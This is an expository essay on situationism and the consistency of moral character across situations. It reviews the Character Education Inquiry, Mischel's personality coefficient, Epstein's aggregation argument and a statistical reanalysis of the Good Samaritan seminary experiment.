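# Situationism and the consistency of moral character across situations

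## Character traits, situations and what consistency means

Situationism is the view that differences in situation explain and predict what people do better than broad traits such as honesty or compassion. It developed in psychology, among researchers who compared the same people's behavior in several settings and found it less consistent than they had expected. Philosophers later used it against virtue ethics, the family of moral theories centered on good character rather than on rules or outcomes. Both disputes concern how well a person's behavior in one setting, such as being honest, predicts their behavior in another.

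If a man hands back the extra change a cashier gave him by mistake, most people would treat that as some evidence about whether his tax return is honest and whether he would admit an error at work that nobody else had noticed. How good that evidence is depends partly on facts about people that only measurement can supply, and partly on what "honest" and "consistent" mean. Psychologists and philosophers use "consistency" for several different claims, and a result that refutes one may not affect another.

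### Traits as dispositions

A disposition is a property that a thing can have without showing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* explains this with a sugar cube, which is soluble even when dry because it would dissolve if put in water. In the same way, a woman walking alone may be honest even though she has nobody to deceive, because honesty refers to what she would do if an occasion for lying arose.

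People don't always act on their traits, so the definition of a trait needs a probability. The philosopher John Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, states it as a conditional: if a person has a virtue, then in a situation that calls for it, they will show the fitting behavior with some probability *p* markedly above chance. Much of the dispute over character is about which situations this definition should cover and how large *p* must be.

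A character trait is a lasting disposition to think, feel and act in a way that others can judge morally good or bad, such as honesty or cruelty. Psychologists usually use the broader concept of a personality trait, which also covers talkativeness and tidiness. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) starts from a definition of a personality trait as a person's typical, automatic way of thinking, feeling and acting that stays much the same over time and across relevant situations. Because this definition requires consistency, a finding of thorough inconsistency would count against the trait's existence, not only its strength.

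The same paper separates traits from states, which are the momentary feelings, thoughts and acts that express a trait. Much personality research uses the Big Five, a set of broad dimensions that includes extraversion and agreeableness. In earlier work that Bauditz and colleagues cite, differences between people account for only 18 to 33 percent of the variation in Big Five states. The rest is variation within each person, who may be outgoing at noon and withdrawn by four. Having a trait therefore doesn't mean behaving the same way all day. These figures are for characteristics such as sociability and worry, so they don't establish how consistent honesty is.

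Behavior is evidence of a character trait, but it is only part of the trait. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) points out, someone who deals fairly only for fear of getting caught is not an honest person. An honest person treats "that would be a lie" as a reason against saying something, dislikes dishonesty in others and prefers honest friends. One honest act, or even a run of similar ones, is therefore weak evidence that someone is honest, especially when the observer does not know why the person acted.

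This picture of virtue comes from Aristotle, who thought that people acquire virtues by practice. They become brave by doing brave acts, and the resulting disposition is firm and hard to change. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he holds that the truly good person "will never do the acts that are hateful and mean" and bears even great misfortunes nobly. Modern defenders often soften this standard by making virtue a matter of degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on virtue ethics, full virtue is rare and most fairly virtuous people have blind spots, so someone who is kind in nearly every situation, including hard ones, may still be less than kind to strangers whose accent they look down on.

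### What counts as a situation

Nobody doubts that situations affect conduct. *People Are Inconsistent*, a chapter of a personality textbook by the psychologist David Funder, published by W. W. Norton, gives everyday examples such as a person who is conscientious at work and sloppy at home. How people behave also depends on who they are with and on unspoken rules, which are stricter in a house of worship than at a party.

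Situations are harder to define. Bauditz and colleagues adopt a definition of a situation as a set of circumstances outside the person, with properties that an observer could measure and that the person may perceive and interpret. They distinguish three levels of description. Cues are the measurable facts, such as a conference room, colleagues around the table and a presentation to prepare. Characteristics are the meanings a person attaches to the cues, so the same room can be stressful for one colleague and energizing for another. Classes are broader groupings, such as professional or social occasions.

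A person's psychological situation is the situation as they understand it, and it can differ between people whose outward circumstances are identical. Bauditz and colleagues give the example of two commuters in the same traffic jam, one of whom feels trapped while the other enjoys the music.

Whether someone counts as inconsistent can depend on whether a situation is described as an observer sees it or as the person understands it. Suppose an employee says nothing about a colleague's false figure on Monday and corrects a similar one on Thursday. An observer who records two meetings in the same room will judge her inconsistent. But if she took Monday's figure for a harmless rounding, she did not see honesty as being at issue that day. Doris developed his case in *Lack of Character*, and a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he gives no satisfactory account of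 what counts as a situation. The objection has some force, because every claim about consistency needs a way to tell whether two occasions are the same situation.

### Stability over time, consistency across situations

Temporal stability is behavior that stays the same when the same kind of situation recurs. Cross-situational consistency is behavior that fits the same trait across different kinds of situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) illustrates both with temperance. A woman who eats moderately at restaurants month after month shows stability. To show consistency, she must also eat moderately at home and when alone, and be moderate in drinking and sexual activity.

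A person's behavior can be predictable without being consistent across situations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who tells the truth to her friends but consistently lies to her parents and teachers. Anyone who knew this pattern could predict what she would do, but few people would call her honest.

Philosophers distinguish between global and local traits. A global trait, which Doris also calls robust, shows itself across widely different relevant situations, including those where acting well is awkward or requires sacrifice. A local trait is a stable disposition tied to one narrow kind of situation, such as honesty when marking one's own test. Jonathan Webber, in *Virtue, character and situation*, mentions courage when sailing in rough weather with friends and temperance at office parties.

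The situations can be even narrower. Doris allows that a person might reliably help a stranger after finding a coin in a phone booth and reliably fail to help when there is no coin. He accepts that many people have such local traits but is skeptical of global ones.

Local traits would also explain why acquaintances seem so consistent. People mostly meet one another in the same few settings, and Doris argues that a regular life in regular surroundings produces regular behavior, whether or not the person has a broad trait. A colleague who sees a man only at work would have to observe him in other settings to tell whether his honesty is global or limited to work.

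In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, Diener and Larsen (1984) measured stability over time and consistency across situations separately. Their 42 participants filled in reports on 3,512 occasions sampled at random from their lives. Responses that were more stable also tended to be more consistent, which suggests that stability and consistency have something in common. People who were more consistent across one pair of situations also tended to be more consistent across others. The reports dealt with feelings and everyday responses, so the results do not necessarily extend to moral conduct.

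### Level and order

Consistency across situations can mean two things. Absolute consistency means that a person's behavior stays at about the same level from one situation to the next. Rank-order consistency means that people keep their order relative to one another, even if everyone's level changes. *The Person-Situation Debate*, another chapter of Funder's W. W. Norton textbook, uses talkativeness as an example. Almost everybody talks more at a party than in a queue at an American driving license office, but the most talkative person at the party is probably also the most talkative in the queue.

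Personality psychologists mostly use "consistency" to mean that people keep the same rank order on a trait across situations, because they study differences between people. Moral philosophers tend to care about how much of the trait a person shows, regardless of how others behave. In everyday speech, "she is honest" can mean either that she is more honest than most people or that she is honest enough to trust.

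The usual measure of rank-order consistency is the correlation coefficient, written *r*. Give each person in a group two scores, one for each situation. The coefficient summarizes how far those who score above the group's average in one situation also score above the average in the other, and by corresponding amounts. It runs from −1 to +1. At +1 the second score follows exactly from the first along a rising straight line; near 0 there is no such tendency; below 0, high scorers in one situation tend to be low scorers in the other. Each score counts relative to its own group's average, so a change that lowers everybody by the same amount leaves the correlation exactly where it was. (The ordinary coefficient also takes account of the distances between people. A variant computed on ranks alone looks only at their order.)

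The practical meaning of a given correlation is less obvious. W. W. Norton's *Evaluating Assessment and Research* recommends a way of interpreting it that the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Donald Rubin devised. Their method uses an example of 200 people, half of them above the middle on each of two scores. With a correlation of 0, 50 of the 100 people in the upper half on the first score are also in the upper half on the second. With .30 the number is 65, and with .40 it is 70. The number is always 50 plus 50 times the correlation.

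Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, add comparisons from ordinary life. Height and weight correlate at .44 among American adults, and elevation and average yearly temperature at −.34. The pain relief from drugs such as ibuprofen is equivalent to a correlation of about .14. Funder and Ozer also object to the common habit of squaring correlations, which turns .30 into "9 percent of the variance explained" and makes it sound trivial. In their example, a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The dime is worth twice as much as the nickel, and its correlation with the winnings is twice as high, .89 against .45. Squaring gives 80 percent against 20, which wrongly suggests that the dime matters four times as much.

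### Five people in two situations

In an invented example that combines these distinctions, five people each have some probability of helping a stranger who has dropped a bag of shopping. The probability depends on whether they are at leisure or under pressure, such as when they are late to meet an impatient superior. The last column contains the same numbers as the one before it, but assigned to different people.

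| Person | At leisure | Under pressure | Under pressure, reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | .95 | .30 | .02 |
| Ben | .80 | .12 | .30 |
| Cora | .65 | .05 | .01 |
| Dan | .45 | .02 | .12 |
| Eve | .30 | .01 | .05 |
| Mean | .63 | .10 | .10 |

Pressure makes everyone less likely to help. The average probability of helping falls from .63 to .10, and Ann under pressure is no more likely to help than Eve at leisure. Someone who had to forecast behavior and could ask only one question would do well to ask about the situation. Yet people stay in the same order, so the rank correlation between the first two columns is exactly 1. The ordinary correlation is .88 only because the gaps between people change in size. Under pressure, Ann is still thirty times as likely to help as Eve. A large situational effect can therefore coexist with a real trait, and evidence for one is not evidence against the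 other.

In the reshuffled column the average is again .10, so the effect of pressure is just as large as before, but the correlation with behavior at leisure drops to .16. An experimenter who tested one group at leisure and a different group under pressure would find about 63 percent helping in the first and 10 percent in the second in either version. This design can measure the effect of a situation very well, but it cannot show whether people keep the same rank order, because no one is tested in both conditions.

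Real observers also see only whether Ann helps on one occasion, which doesn't reveal her probability of helping. Suppose a large population contained equal numbers of people like Ann, Ben, Cora, Dan and Eve, with the original figures, and a researcher watched each person once at leisure and once under pressure, scoring 1 for helping and 0 otherwise. The correlation between the two scores would be only about .15. If the researcher instead watched everyone twice at leisure, the correlation would be no higher than .23, even though no one's disposition had changed.

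Single acts can therefore correlate weakly across situations even when the order of people's dispositions stays exactly the same. Aggregation addresses this by averaging many observations of each person, so that the accidents of single occasions cancel out. With ten occasions of each kind per person, the correlation between behavior at leisure and under pressure would rise to about .59. Diener and Larsen similarly found that, in real lives, single responses were seldom highly consistent, while people's average levels were mostly stable and consistent.

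Even so, none of the five can be relied on to help. Ann is the most helpful, yet under pressure she walks past seven times in ten. Averaging more observations would measure her rate of helping more precisely but would not raise it. If compassion required even a .80 probability of helping in every situation that called for it, only Ann and Ben would meet the standard at leisure, and nobody would under pressure, so those two would have at most a local trait. The table therefore supports both a psychologist who reports a strong trait of helpfulness in this group and a philosopher who reports that nobody in it is dependably compassionate.

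### How the dispute arose

Studies in the late 1920s, including Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May's research on honesty in schoolchildren, had already found that people's rankings relative to one another were much less consistent across situations than the trait view had led investigators to expect. The open dispute began in 1968, when Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* that behavior is too inconsistent for global traits to characterize individuals accurately. He coined the term "personality coefficient" for the modest correlations typical of the field. Psychologists debated the issue for about two decades, though many had abandoned situationism by the 1980s. William Fleeson later proposed, in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, that situationists were right about behavior at a given moment and defenders of traits were right about how a person acts over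 long periods. Philosophers joined the debate late. Doris, in his 1998 article, and Gilbert Harman, in 1999, argued that the experiments undercut the psychology on which Aristotelian virtue ethics depends.

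## Honesty across situations and the size of trait correlations

The largest study of whether people are consistently honest is the Character Education Inquiry, which tested schoolchildren. Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and Mark May, a psychologist, directed it at Teachers College, Columbia University, and published the results in three volumes between 1928 and 1930. According to *Aristotelian Moral Psychology and the Situationist Challenge*, the philosophical case against broad character traits has rested largely on four studies, of which the Inquiry is the earliest. Psychologists have disagreed about the same data, mostly over how many acts to add together before judging whether a person is consistent.

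### The Character Education Inquiry

The Inquiry began with a practical worry about schools. Most American educators of the 1920s believed that teachers could instill honesty in the classroom and that children would then be honest in the rest of their lives. May challenged this belief at a Chicago conference in February 1928, according to Fairchild's (2006) dissertation on the Inquiry and its influence. He argued that if conduct is specific to circumstances, habits transfer only to situations that share elements with those in which the child learned them, which makes character education much harder.

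Hartshorne and May wanted to observe conduct directly instead of asking about it. For the first volume, *Studies in deceit* (1928), they tested 10,865 pupils for about four hours each on average. The children were roughly eight to sixteen years old, and many of the larger groups came from grades five to eight (usually ages ten to fourteen). They were drawn from 23 populations, including city and village schools, expensive private schools and an orphanage. Including the later work on generosity and self-control, the Inquiry gave more than 170,000 tests.

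Each test had to feel natural to the child, arouse no suspicion and leave a record of how much the child had cheated. The investigators called one method duplicating. They gave a class a test, such as 120 multiple-choice questions on the meanings of words, then collected the papers and secretly copied them. At a later lesson the pupils got their unmarked papers back with an answer key and graded themselves. The teacher was absent, and the examiner who had taken over paid no attention to the class. The investigators then compared each paper with its copy to see which answers the pupil had changed or added.

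In the peeping tests, children tried to solve a puzzle with their eyes shut. The chance of solving one wooden-block puzzle three times running without looking was 1 in 4,096, so a child who reported three successes had almost certainly looked. Other tests gave children a chance to inflate their scores in athletic contests, cheat at party games or get forbidden help with work done at home. To test for lying, the investigators asked pupils whether they had cheated. They also asked about approved and disapproved conduct in general, because some children would claim to be better than they were.

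To test for stealing, the investigators handed every pupil a box of puzzles that also contained a dime. The coin seemed to belong to a puzzle that the examiner showed the class but did not ask anyone to solve. At the end the pupils carried their boxes to a large container at the front of the room. The investigators had secretly numbered the boxes to match the seating plan, so they could tell who had kept the dime.

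Hartshorne and May also tried handing out two slightly different versions of a test, so that a pupil who copied from a neighbor would copy wrong answers. They gave up on this method because they often could not tell whether anyone had copied, even with the seating plan.

### What the correlations showed

Children who cheated more than their classmates on one test of honesty were only slightly more likely to do so on the others. Whether a girl kept the dime, for example, did little to predict whether she would alter her word test. Any one test correlated on average only about .20 with any other, and in a commonly cited summary the average across different kinds of deception is .23. If honesty were a single strong trait, these correlations would be higher.

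Correlations were much higher when the situation stayed nearly the same. Copying from an answer key on a general information test in March correlated close to .80 with copying from a key on a parallel test in October. This shows that copying in this situation was stable over time, but it does not show a general tendency to deceive.

Correlations also rose when the investigators combined tests into batteries. A battery of copying tests correlated .52 with a battery covering other types of classroom cheating. The second volume covered "service", which the investigators measured with five tests of generosity and cooperation. In one, each child received a pencil case with ten articles as a present and could anonymously give any of them to children who had none. Hidden marks let the investigators trace the gifts. Single service tests again correlated about .20 with one another, but the total score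 on all five correlated .61 with the child's reputation for helpfulness among teachers and classmates.

Hartshorne and May put most weight on the low correlations between single tests. They concluded that "neither deceit nor honesty are unified character traits" and explained conduct by what they called the doctrine of specificity. On this view, whether a child cheats depends on the nature of the situation, what the child has already learned in similar situations, and how well the child understands what the behavior implies. What consistency the children had was in place before fifth grade and grew little by eighth. Hartshorne and May inferred that urging pupils to be honest did not necessarily change their conduct, and they advised schools to have pupils regularly practice acting honestly in particular situations.

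*Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (Hartshorne and May, 1927) reported that the relation between what individual children knew about right and wrong and how they behaved was "nearly negligible". Scores on a test of moral comprehension correlated only −.18 with illegitimate use of an answer sheet. Across the averages of 16 school classes, however, the correlation was −.80, so classes with more moral knowledge tended to cheat less. Differences in intelligence between the classes did not explain this, since the correlation was still −.73 with intelligence held constant. Averaging alone did not explain it either, because if pupils had been assigned to classes at random, the class averages would have correlated no more strongly than the individual scores. Hartshorne and May suspected that the teacher, the school or a growing group tradition improved both knowledge and conduct without linking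 the two in any individual child.

The doctrine of specificity claims more than these tests can support. Hartshorne and May knew that they had sampled only certain situations and said that they had not measured deception in general. They also treated motive as a separate problem. A boy who alters his arithmetic paper but reports his long jump truthfully may care about marks and not about sport, in which case only the arithmetic test tempted him. Ability also affects temptation, since a pupil who already knows the answers has less reason to consult the key, and the Inquiry reported a high correlation between intelligence and honesty. Such differences between tests would lower the correlations even if each child's willingness to deceive were the same in every situation.

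### Looking for a general factor

Other psychologists soon reanalyzed the figures to look for a common factor. In *General and Specific Factors in Character* (1934), Maller applied a method that Charles Spearman had developed for intelligence tests. If a single factor accounts for all the correlations between four tests, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, then the correlation of *a* with *b* times that of *c* with *d* should equal the correlation of *a* with *c* times that of *b* with *d*, apart from sampling error. The difference between the two products is called the tetrad difference. Maller took the results as evidence of a common factor in honesty, cooperation, persistence and self-restraint, and interpreted it as a readiness to give up an immediate gain for a larger one later. The method tests whether one factor is enough to explain the correlations, but not how strong that factor is, so tests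 that correlate at .05 can pass as easily as tests that correlate at .70.

In *Generality of honesty reconsidered* (1963), Roger Burton set aside the less reliable tests and analyzed the correlations among the rest. He found that a general factor accounted for about 35 to 40 percent of the variance, and concluded that children bring some underlying honesty to tempting situations. He still agreed with Hartshorne and May that children are not simply either wholly honest or wholly dishonest, and he expected honesty to carry over more readily between similar situations.

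A factor of that size is nearly the same finding as a correlation of .20, although it sounds more impressive. When *k* tests all correlate *r* with one another, the largest component accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the total variance. For six tests with *r* = .25, this is 37.5 percent. Six unrelated tests would still give 17 percent, because each contributes a sixth of the variance. Burton's reanalysis therefore makes it hard to claim that honesty has no generality, but the correlations between individual tests are still weak.

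### Mischel's personality coefficient

Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) widened the issue from honesty to personality as a whole. Mischel reviewed decades of research on moral conduct, dependency, aggression, attitudes to authority and other characteristics, and found similarly modest correlations in most of it. The main exceptions were intelligence and some related abilities, which were considerably more consistent.

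Mischel defined the personality coefficient more narrowly than many later discussions suggest. Funder (2009) reprints the passage in *Persons, behaviors and situations*. Mischel applied the term to the correlation of .20 to .30 that researchers typically find when they infer a personality dimension from a questionnaire and relate it to responses of another kind. Two questionnaires often correlate much better with each other, but Mischel thought that this showed little about conduct, since the same person fills in both. The personality coefficient also differs from the figure of about .20 in the Inquiry, which relates one act to another. People often confuse these similar numbers, but a low personality coefficient could result from a poor questionnaire, whereas a low correlation between two acts doesn't depend on anyone's self-description.

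Mischel later recalled that investigators since Hartshorne and May had assumed that stable personality would show up as a stable rank order of people from one situation to another. He thought this assumption had led them to look for it in the wrong places. He accepted that behavior is quite stable over time. According to Diener and Larsen, he thought that people believe in broad traits because they see this stability, much as Doris later argued.

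The psychologist Richard Nisbett raised the upper limit from .30 to .40 in 1980, and Funder cites work by Stephan Ahadi and Ed Diener, who argued that .40 is close to the most one can expect if behavior has many causes. In the simplest case, *n* independent influences contribute equally to an act and together determine it completely, so each correlates 1/√*n* with it. The correlation is .50 with four influences and .30 with eleven. A trait could thus be as important as any other cause of an act and still predict that act poorly.

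### Adding tests together

Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel that single items of behavior are usually too unreliable and too narrow in scope to measure a broad trait. A pupil's score on one test reflects a lasting disposition, but also a headache, a quarrel at breakfast, a dislike of arithmetic and where the pupil happened to sit. Epstein's remedy was to aggregate many items, which psychologists already took for granted in intelligence testing, where they don't judge a child on one question.

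In 1979 Epstein published four studies in which he followed people over many days, recording things including moods, social behavior and small mistakes. Behavior on one day poorly predicted behavior on another. As he averaged over more days, the correlations rose to high levels for self-ratings, ratings by others and behavior that an observer could count.

In *Behavioral Development and Construct Validity*, J. Philippe Rushton, Charles Brainerd and Michael Pressley (1983) applied the argument to the Character Education Inquiry. They pointed out that the original volumes already contained the evidence for a general trait, in the correlations between batteries. In their view, Hartshorne and May had based their conclusion on single tests when they should have used the totals.

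A formula that psychologists call Spearman–Brown gives the effect of adding tests together. Suppose that every test correlates *r* with every other, and that the scores on each have been scaled to a variance of 1. The total over *k* tests then has a variance of *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*. The first term comes from the separate tests, and the second from the *k*(*k* − 1) pairings between different tests. Now take a second set of *k* tests of the same kind. Each of the *k* tests in the first set correlates *r* with each of the *k* tests in the second, so the covariance between the two totals is *k*²*r*. Dividing this covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the totals:

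reliability of *k* tests = *k* *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

For the Inquiry's typical correlation of .20, the formula gives 1.8/2.6, or .69, for nine tests and 4/4.8, or .83, for twenty. For five tests it gives .56, which is close to the observed correlation of .61 between the five service tests combined and reputation, although reputation is a different sort of measure from a second set of tests.

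The figure of .83 is the correlation between the total on twenty tests and the total on twenty fresh tests. It is easily misread as a measure of how accurately twenty tests predict what a child will do next. That accuracy depends on the correlation between the total and one further test, which equals the square root of the product of *r* and the reliability. This correlation grows far more slowly with the number of tests, as the last column shows.

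| Tests in the total | Correlation with a second total of the same length | Correlation with one new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .20 |
| 5 | .56 | .33 |
| 9 | .69 | .37 |
| 20 | .83 | .41 |
| 100 | .96 | .44 |

The correlations in the last column cannot exceed the square root of .20, about .45, however many tests go into the total. Adding tests improves the estimate of a child's general tendency, but that estimate contains no information about the peculiarities of the next temptation.

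The formula also assumes that the tests sample the situations one cares about and correlate about equally with one another. Twenty classroom tests with an answer key would produce a very reliable score for using answer keys, but that score might be nearly useless for predicting theft. Epstein himself warned that inappropriate aggregation can lose information and reduce reliability and validity.

### Conscientious students

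The next exchange was mainly about whether Epstein had shown consistency or only stability. His studies mostly compared people with themselves on different days. Mischel and his colleague Philip Peake thought this showed that people have stable habits, which nobody had denied. They wanted to know whether careful measurement would also show consistency between different kinds of behavior that belong to the same trait.

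*Beyond Déjà Vu in the Search for Cross-Situational Consistency* (1982) reports Mischel and Peake's study of 63 students at Carleton College, a small residential college in Minnesota. *Consistency in Social Behavior*, a Columbia University project description that appears to come from the same line of research, explains that a small campus suits this work because investigators can observe the same students' conscientiousness and friendliness repeatedly and in many contexts. Mischel and Peake measured conscientiousness through 19 kinds of behavior, such as attending classes, handing in assignments on time, taking thorough notes and keeping a tidy room, and observed most of these on several occasions.

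For single observations, the same behavior on two occasions correlated .29 on average, and two different behaviors correlated .08. Mischel and Peake then averaged each behavior over all the occasions it was observed. Stability over time rose to .65, much as Epstein would have predicted, but the average correlation between different behaviors rose only to .13. A student who was reliably punctual with assignments was only slightly more likely than others to have a tidy room.

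These numbers are evidence against the view that low consistency is simply measurement error. Psychologists can estimate what a correlation would be with perfect measurement by dividing it by the reliability of the measures. If .65 is a fair estimate of how reliable each averaged behavior was, the correlation of .13 becomes .20. On this estimate, punctuality and tidiness would be only weakly related even if they were measured perfectly. A student's tidiness and punctuality apparently have mostly different causes.

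Mischel and Peake also asked the students how consistent they thought they were. Those who saw themselves as consistently conscientious were more stable over time in the behaviors most typical of the trait, but they were no more consistent from one kind of behavior to another. This supported Mischel's suspicion that people mistake stability over time for consistency across situations.

In *The stability of confusion* (1983), Epstein replied that Mischel and Peake had averaged only over occasions and should have averaged over situations as well. Averaging ten observations of a student's desk gives a good measure of how tidy the desk is, but there is no reason to expect it to measure a broad trait. A score for conscientiousness also has to include the student's notes, lectures and assignments. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the total of 19 behaviors that correlate .13 on average has a reliability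 of .74. By this calculation, Mischel and Peake's own data contain a fairly reliable difference between more and less conscientious students.

Both sides were right about the quantity they had chosen. The correlation of .13 describes how well one kind of conscientious behavior predicts another, and .74 describes how well a broad sample of such behavior ranks students overall. Critics also doubted that all 19 behaviors belonged to one trait, since someone may dress carelessly and still be a diligent student. If they were right, a narrower selection would have produced higher correlations, but it would also have measured a narrower trait. Mischel and Peake's figure of .13 is the more troubling one for the philosophical dispute, because people who call a colleague conscientious usually expect to be able to infer the state of her records from her punctuality, and they seldom have 19 measures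 of her behavior to combine.

### Situations on the same scale

Mischel's review was persuasive largely because a correlation of .30 seemed small and situations seemed to account for the rest. In *Behavior as a Function of the Situation* (1983), David Funder and Daniel Ozer checked this against experiments that psychologists regularly cited as proof of the power of situations. The experimenters had usually reported differences between group averages and tests of statistical significance, which depend heavily on the number of people tested. Funder and Ozer converted these results into correlations. When an experiment compares two groups and reports a *t* statistic, the conversion is *r* = *t*/√(*t*² + *df*), where *df* is the number of participants minus two.

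Expressed as correlations, the situational effects ranged from about .36 to .42. In Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith's experiment on how payment for telling a lie affects what people later believe, the correlation was .36 in absolute value. The number of bystanders correlated .38 with failure to help in an emergency, and being in a hurry correlated .39 with it. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, obedience correlated .42 with how isolated the victim was from the participant and .36 with how close the authority stood. These are among the best-known effects in the field, and ordinary ones are smaller. In 2003, F. D. Richard, Charles Bond and Juli Stokes-Zoota averaged effects from a century of social psychology and found a mean correlation of .21.

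Suppose that 60 percent of people at leisure help a stranger and 20 percent of people under pressure do, with equal numbers in both groups. Most readers would call that a dramatic effect, and the correlation between being at leisure and helping is .41. Anyone who dismisses a trait correlation of .40 as trivial has to dismiss this result too.

The comparison has limits, some of which favor the situationists. Each experiment varied one feature of a situation and kept the others fixed, so a correlation of .39 measures the effect of hurry, not of the whole situation. A real occasion also includes other people, noise, instructions and much else, and the combined effect could be larger. The size of an experimental effect also depends on how different the experimenter makes the conditions, just as a trait correlation depends on how much the people in the sample differ. If a trait correlates .30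 with an act, the unexplained variance includes situational influences, other traits, combinations of trait and situation, and measurement error. Likewise, the variance left unexplained by a situational correlation of .40 can't be attributed to character by default. Funder later rejected the idea that a larger effect of the person must mean a smaller effect of the situation. The example of Ann and the other four helpers illustrates the same point.

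### Predicting one act and predicting many

How well a trait measure predicts behavior depends on how many acts it is based on and how many it is used to predict. If 200 children take twenty varied honesty tests that correlate with one another at .20 on average, Rosenthal and Rubin's conversion implies that about 70 of the 100 more honest children will also be in the more honest half on the next single test, compared with 50 by chance. About 92 will be in the more honest half on the next twenty tests combined. If the children are ranked on only one earlier test, the prediction for the next single test drops to 60 out of 100.

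A child's record is therefore only weak evidence of whether that child will steal if a shopkeeper leaves them alone with the till tonight, and locking the till is safer than relying on the record. A school can predict much more reliably which pupils will cheat most over the coming year, provided that its records come from many different situations. Both predictions concern rank order, meaning how children compare with one another, so even the pupils with the best records may cheat often.

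## Small influences on helping: the Good Samaritan, dime and bystander experiments

Funder and Ozer's correlation of .39 between being in a hurry and failing to help comes from a single experiment with 40 theology students. Philosophers who doubt that people have broad traits often cite that experiment alongside two others, in which whether people helped seemed to depend on finding a coin in a phone booth or being with a stranger who ignored a scream. All three experiments reported very large differences in helping from influences of little moral importance. Later research supports some of these findings much more strongly than others.

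### Seminary students in an alley

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) took their hypotheses from the parable of the Good Samaritan in the Gospel of Luke. A priest and a Levite (a temple official) walk past a man whom robbers have left half dead. A Samaritan, whom respectable believers would have considered an outcast, stops and looks after him. Darley and Batson supposed that the priest and the Levite had religious matters on their minds and appointments to keep. They predicted that thinking about a religious text would not make people more likely to help, and that being in a hurry would make them less likely to. They also expected people who valued religion for its own sake, or as a search for meaning, to help more than people who used it for personal advantage.

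Sixty-seven students at Princeton Theological Seminary filled in questionnaires about their religion. The researchers reached 47 of them by telephone to arrange a second session. They later discarded the data of seven students, four because the students had become suspicious and three because of errors in the procedure.

That session took place over three days in December 1970. Each student came alone to a building where an assistant asked him to record a talk of three to five minutes. Some students read and were to speak on a passage about jobs that suit seminary graduates. The others read the parable. The assistant then explained that space was short, drew a map to an office in the building next door, and finished with one of three remarks. He told some students that people had expected them a few minutes ago and that they had better hurry. He told others that the next assistant was ready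 and they should go right over. He told the rest that no one would be ready for a few minutes, but that they might as well head over.

The route led through an alley, where a man working for the researchers sat slumped in a doorway with his head down and his eyes closed. He coughed twice and groaned as each student went by. Darley and Batson wanted it to be unclear whether he was ill, drunk or even dangerous. If a student stopped, the man said groggily that he had a respiratory condition, had just taken a pill and would be fine after a few minutes' rest. The man scored each student's behavior without knowing which instructions the student had heard.

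| Score | What the student did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Did not notice that the man might need help |
| 1 | Noticed, but offered no help |
| 2 | Did not stop, but helped indirectly, for instance by telling an assistant |
| 3 | Stopped and asked whether the man needed help |
| 4 | Insisted on taking him indoors, then left him |
| 5 | Refused to leave him, or insisted on taking him elsewhere, such as to the infirmary or for coffee |

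The researchers could not tell a score of 0 from a score of 1 by watching the students. After the talk, they therefore gave the students a questionnaire, presented as a survey of ethics, which asked when they had last seen someone who seemed to need help.

The average helping score was 3.0 among students with time to spare, 1.8 among those told to go right over and 0.7 among those who were late. If a score of 2 or more counts as helping, the rates were 63, 45 and 10 percent. Of the students preparing to talk about the parable, 53 percent helped, compared with 29 percent of those preparing to talk about jobs. The effect of the topic was not statistically significant, but the effect of hurry was, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than one time in twenty.

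### How many students the percentages describe

The article does not give the size of each group, so the counts below are inferred from the published averages. Because every student received a whole-number score, an average of 3.8, for example, requires a group whose size is a multiple of five. Only one set of group sizes reproduces all the averages and adds up to 40.

| | Time to spare | Go right over | Late | Total |
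|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk on the parable | 5 | 10 | 4 | 19 |
| Talk on jobs | 3 | 12 | 6 | 21 |
| Both topics | 8 | 22 | 10 | 40 |
| Number who helped | 5 | 10 | 1 | 16 |

Darley and Batson acknowledge that the middle group is so large because of a mistake in the random assignment. The mistake left few students at the extremes, and the well-known figures of 63 and 10 percent represent five students out of eight and one out of ten.

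Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a probability of about .04 that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. If one of the five unhurried helpers had walked on, the probability would have been about .12, and the comparison would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from 8 to 78 percentage points.

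Including the middle group makes the evidence somewhat firmer. Across all 40 students, hurry correlated −.37 with helping, with an interval from about −.07 to −.61. Hurry probably did reduce helping in that alley, but the interval is too wide to tell whether the effect was slight or very large.

The same counts also show plenty of variation that hurry does not explain. Three of the eight students with time to spare did not help. In the middle group, ten helped and twelve did not, although all 22 had heard the same remark from the assistant. Chance details of the walk and differences between the students may each account for some of this variation.

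### The topic of the talk

The experiment is famous largely for its irony. Darley and Batson report that on several occasions a student on his way to speak about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man in the doorway. Stanford SPARQ, a center that summarizes psychological research for practical use, concludes that hurry can lead even a seminary student thinking about the parable to ignore someone in distress. By the inferred counts, only four students were both late and due to talk about the parable. Only one late student helped, so at least three of those four did not.

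Darley and Batson's data do not support the stronger claim, often made alongside the anecdote, that reading the parable made no difference. They nonetheless write in their conclusion that "Thinking about the Good Samaritan did not increase helping behavior." Ten of the 19 students with the parable helped, compared with six of the 21 with the other topic, a gap of 24 percentage points. The interval around the gap runs from about −6 to +54 points, so the parable may have had no effect, or it may have more than doubled the rate of helping.

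A non-significant result is good evidence of no effect only if the study would probably have detected a real one. An experimenter would need about 60 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 24 points. With about 20 in each, the chance was closer to one in three. Darley and Batson counted the result as confirming their prediction that the parable would not increase helping, but a prediction of no increase is very easy to confirm with a small study.

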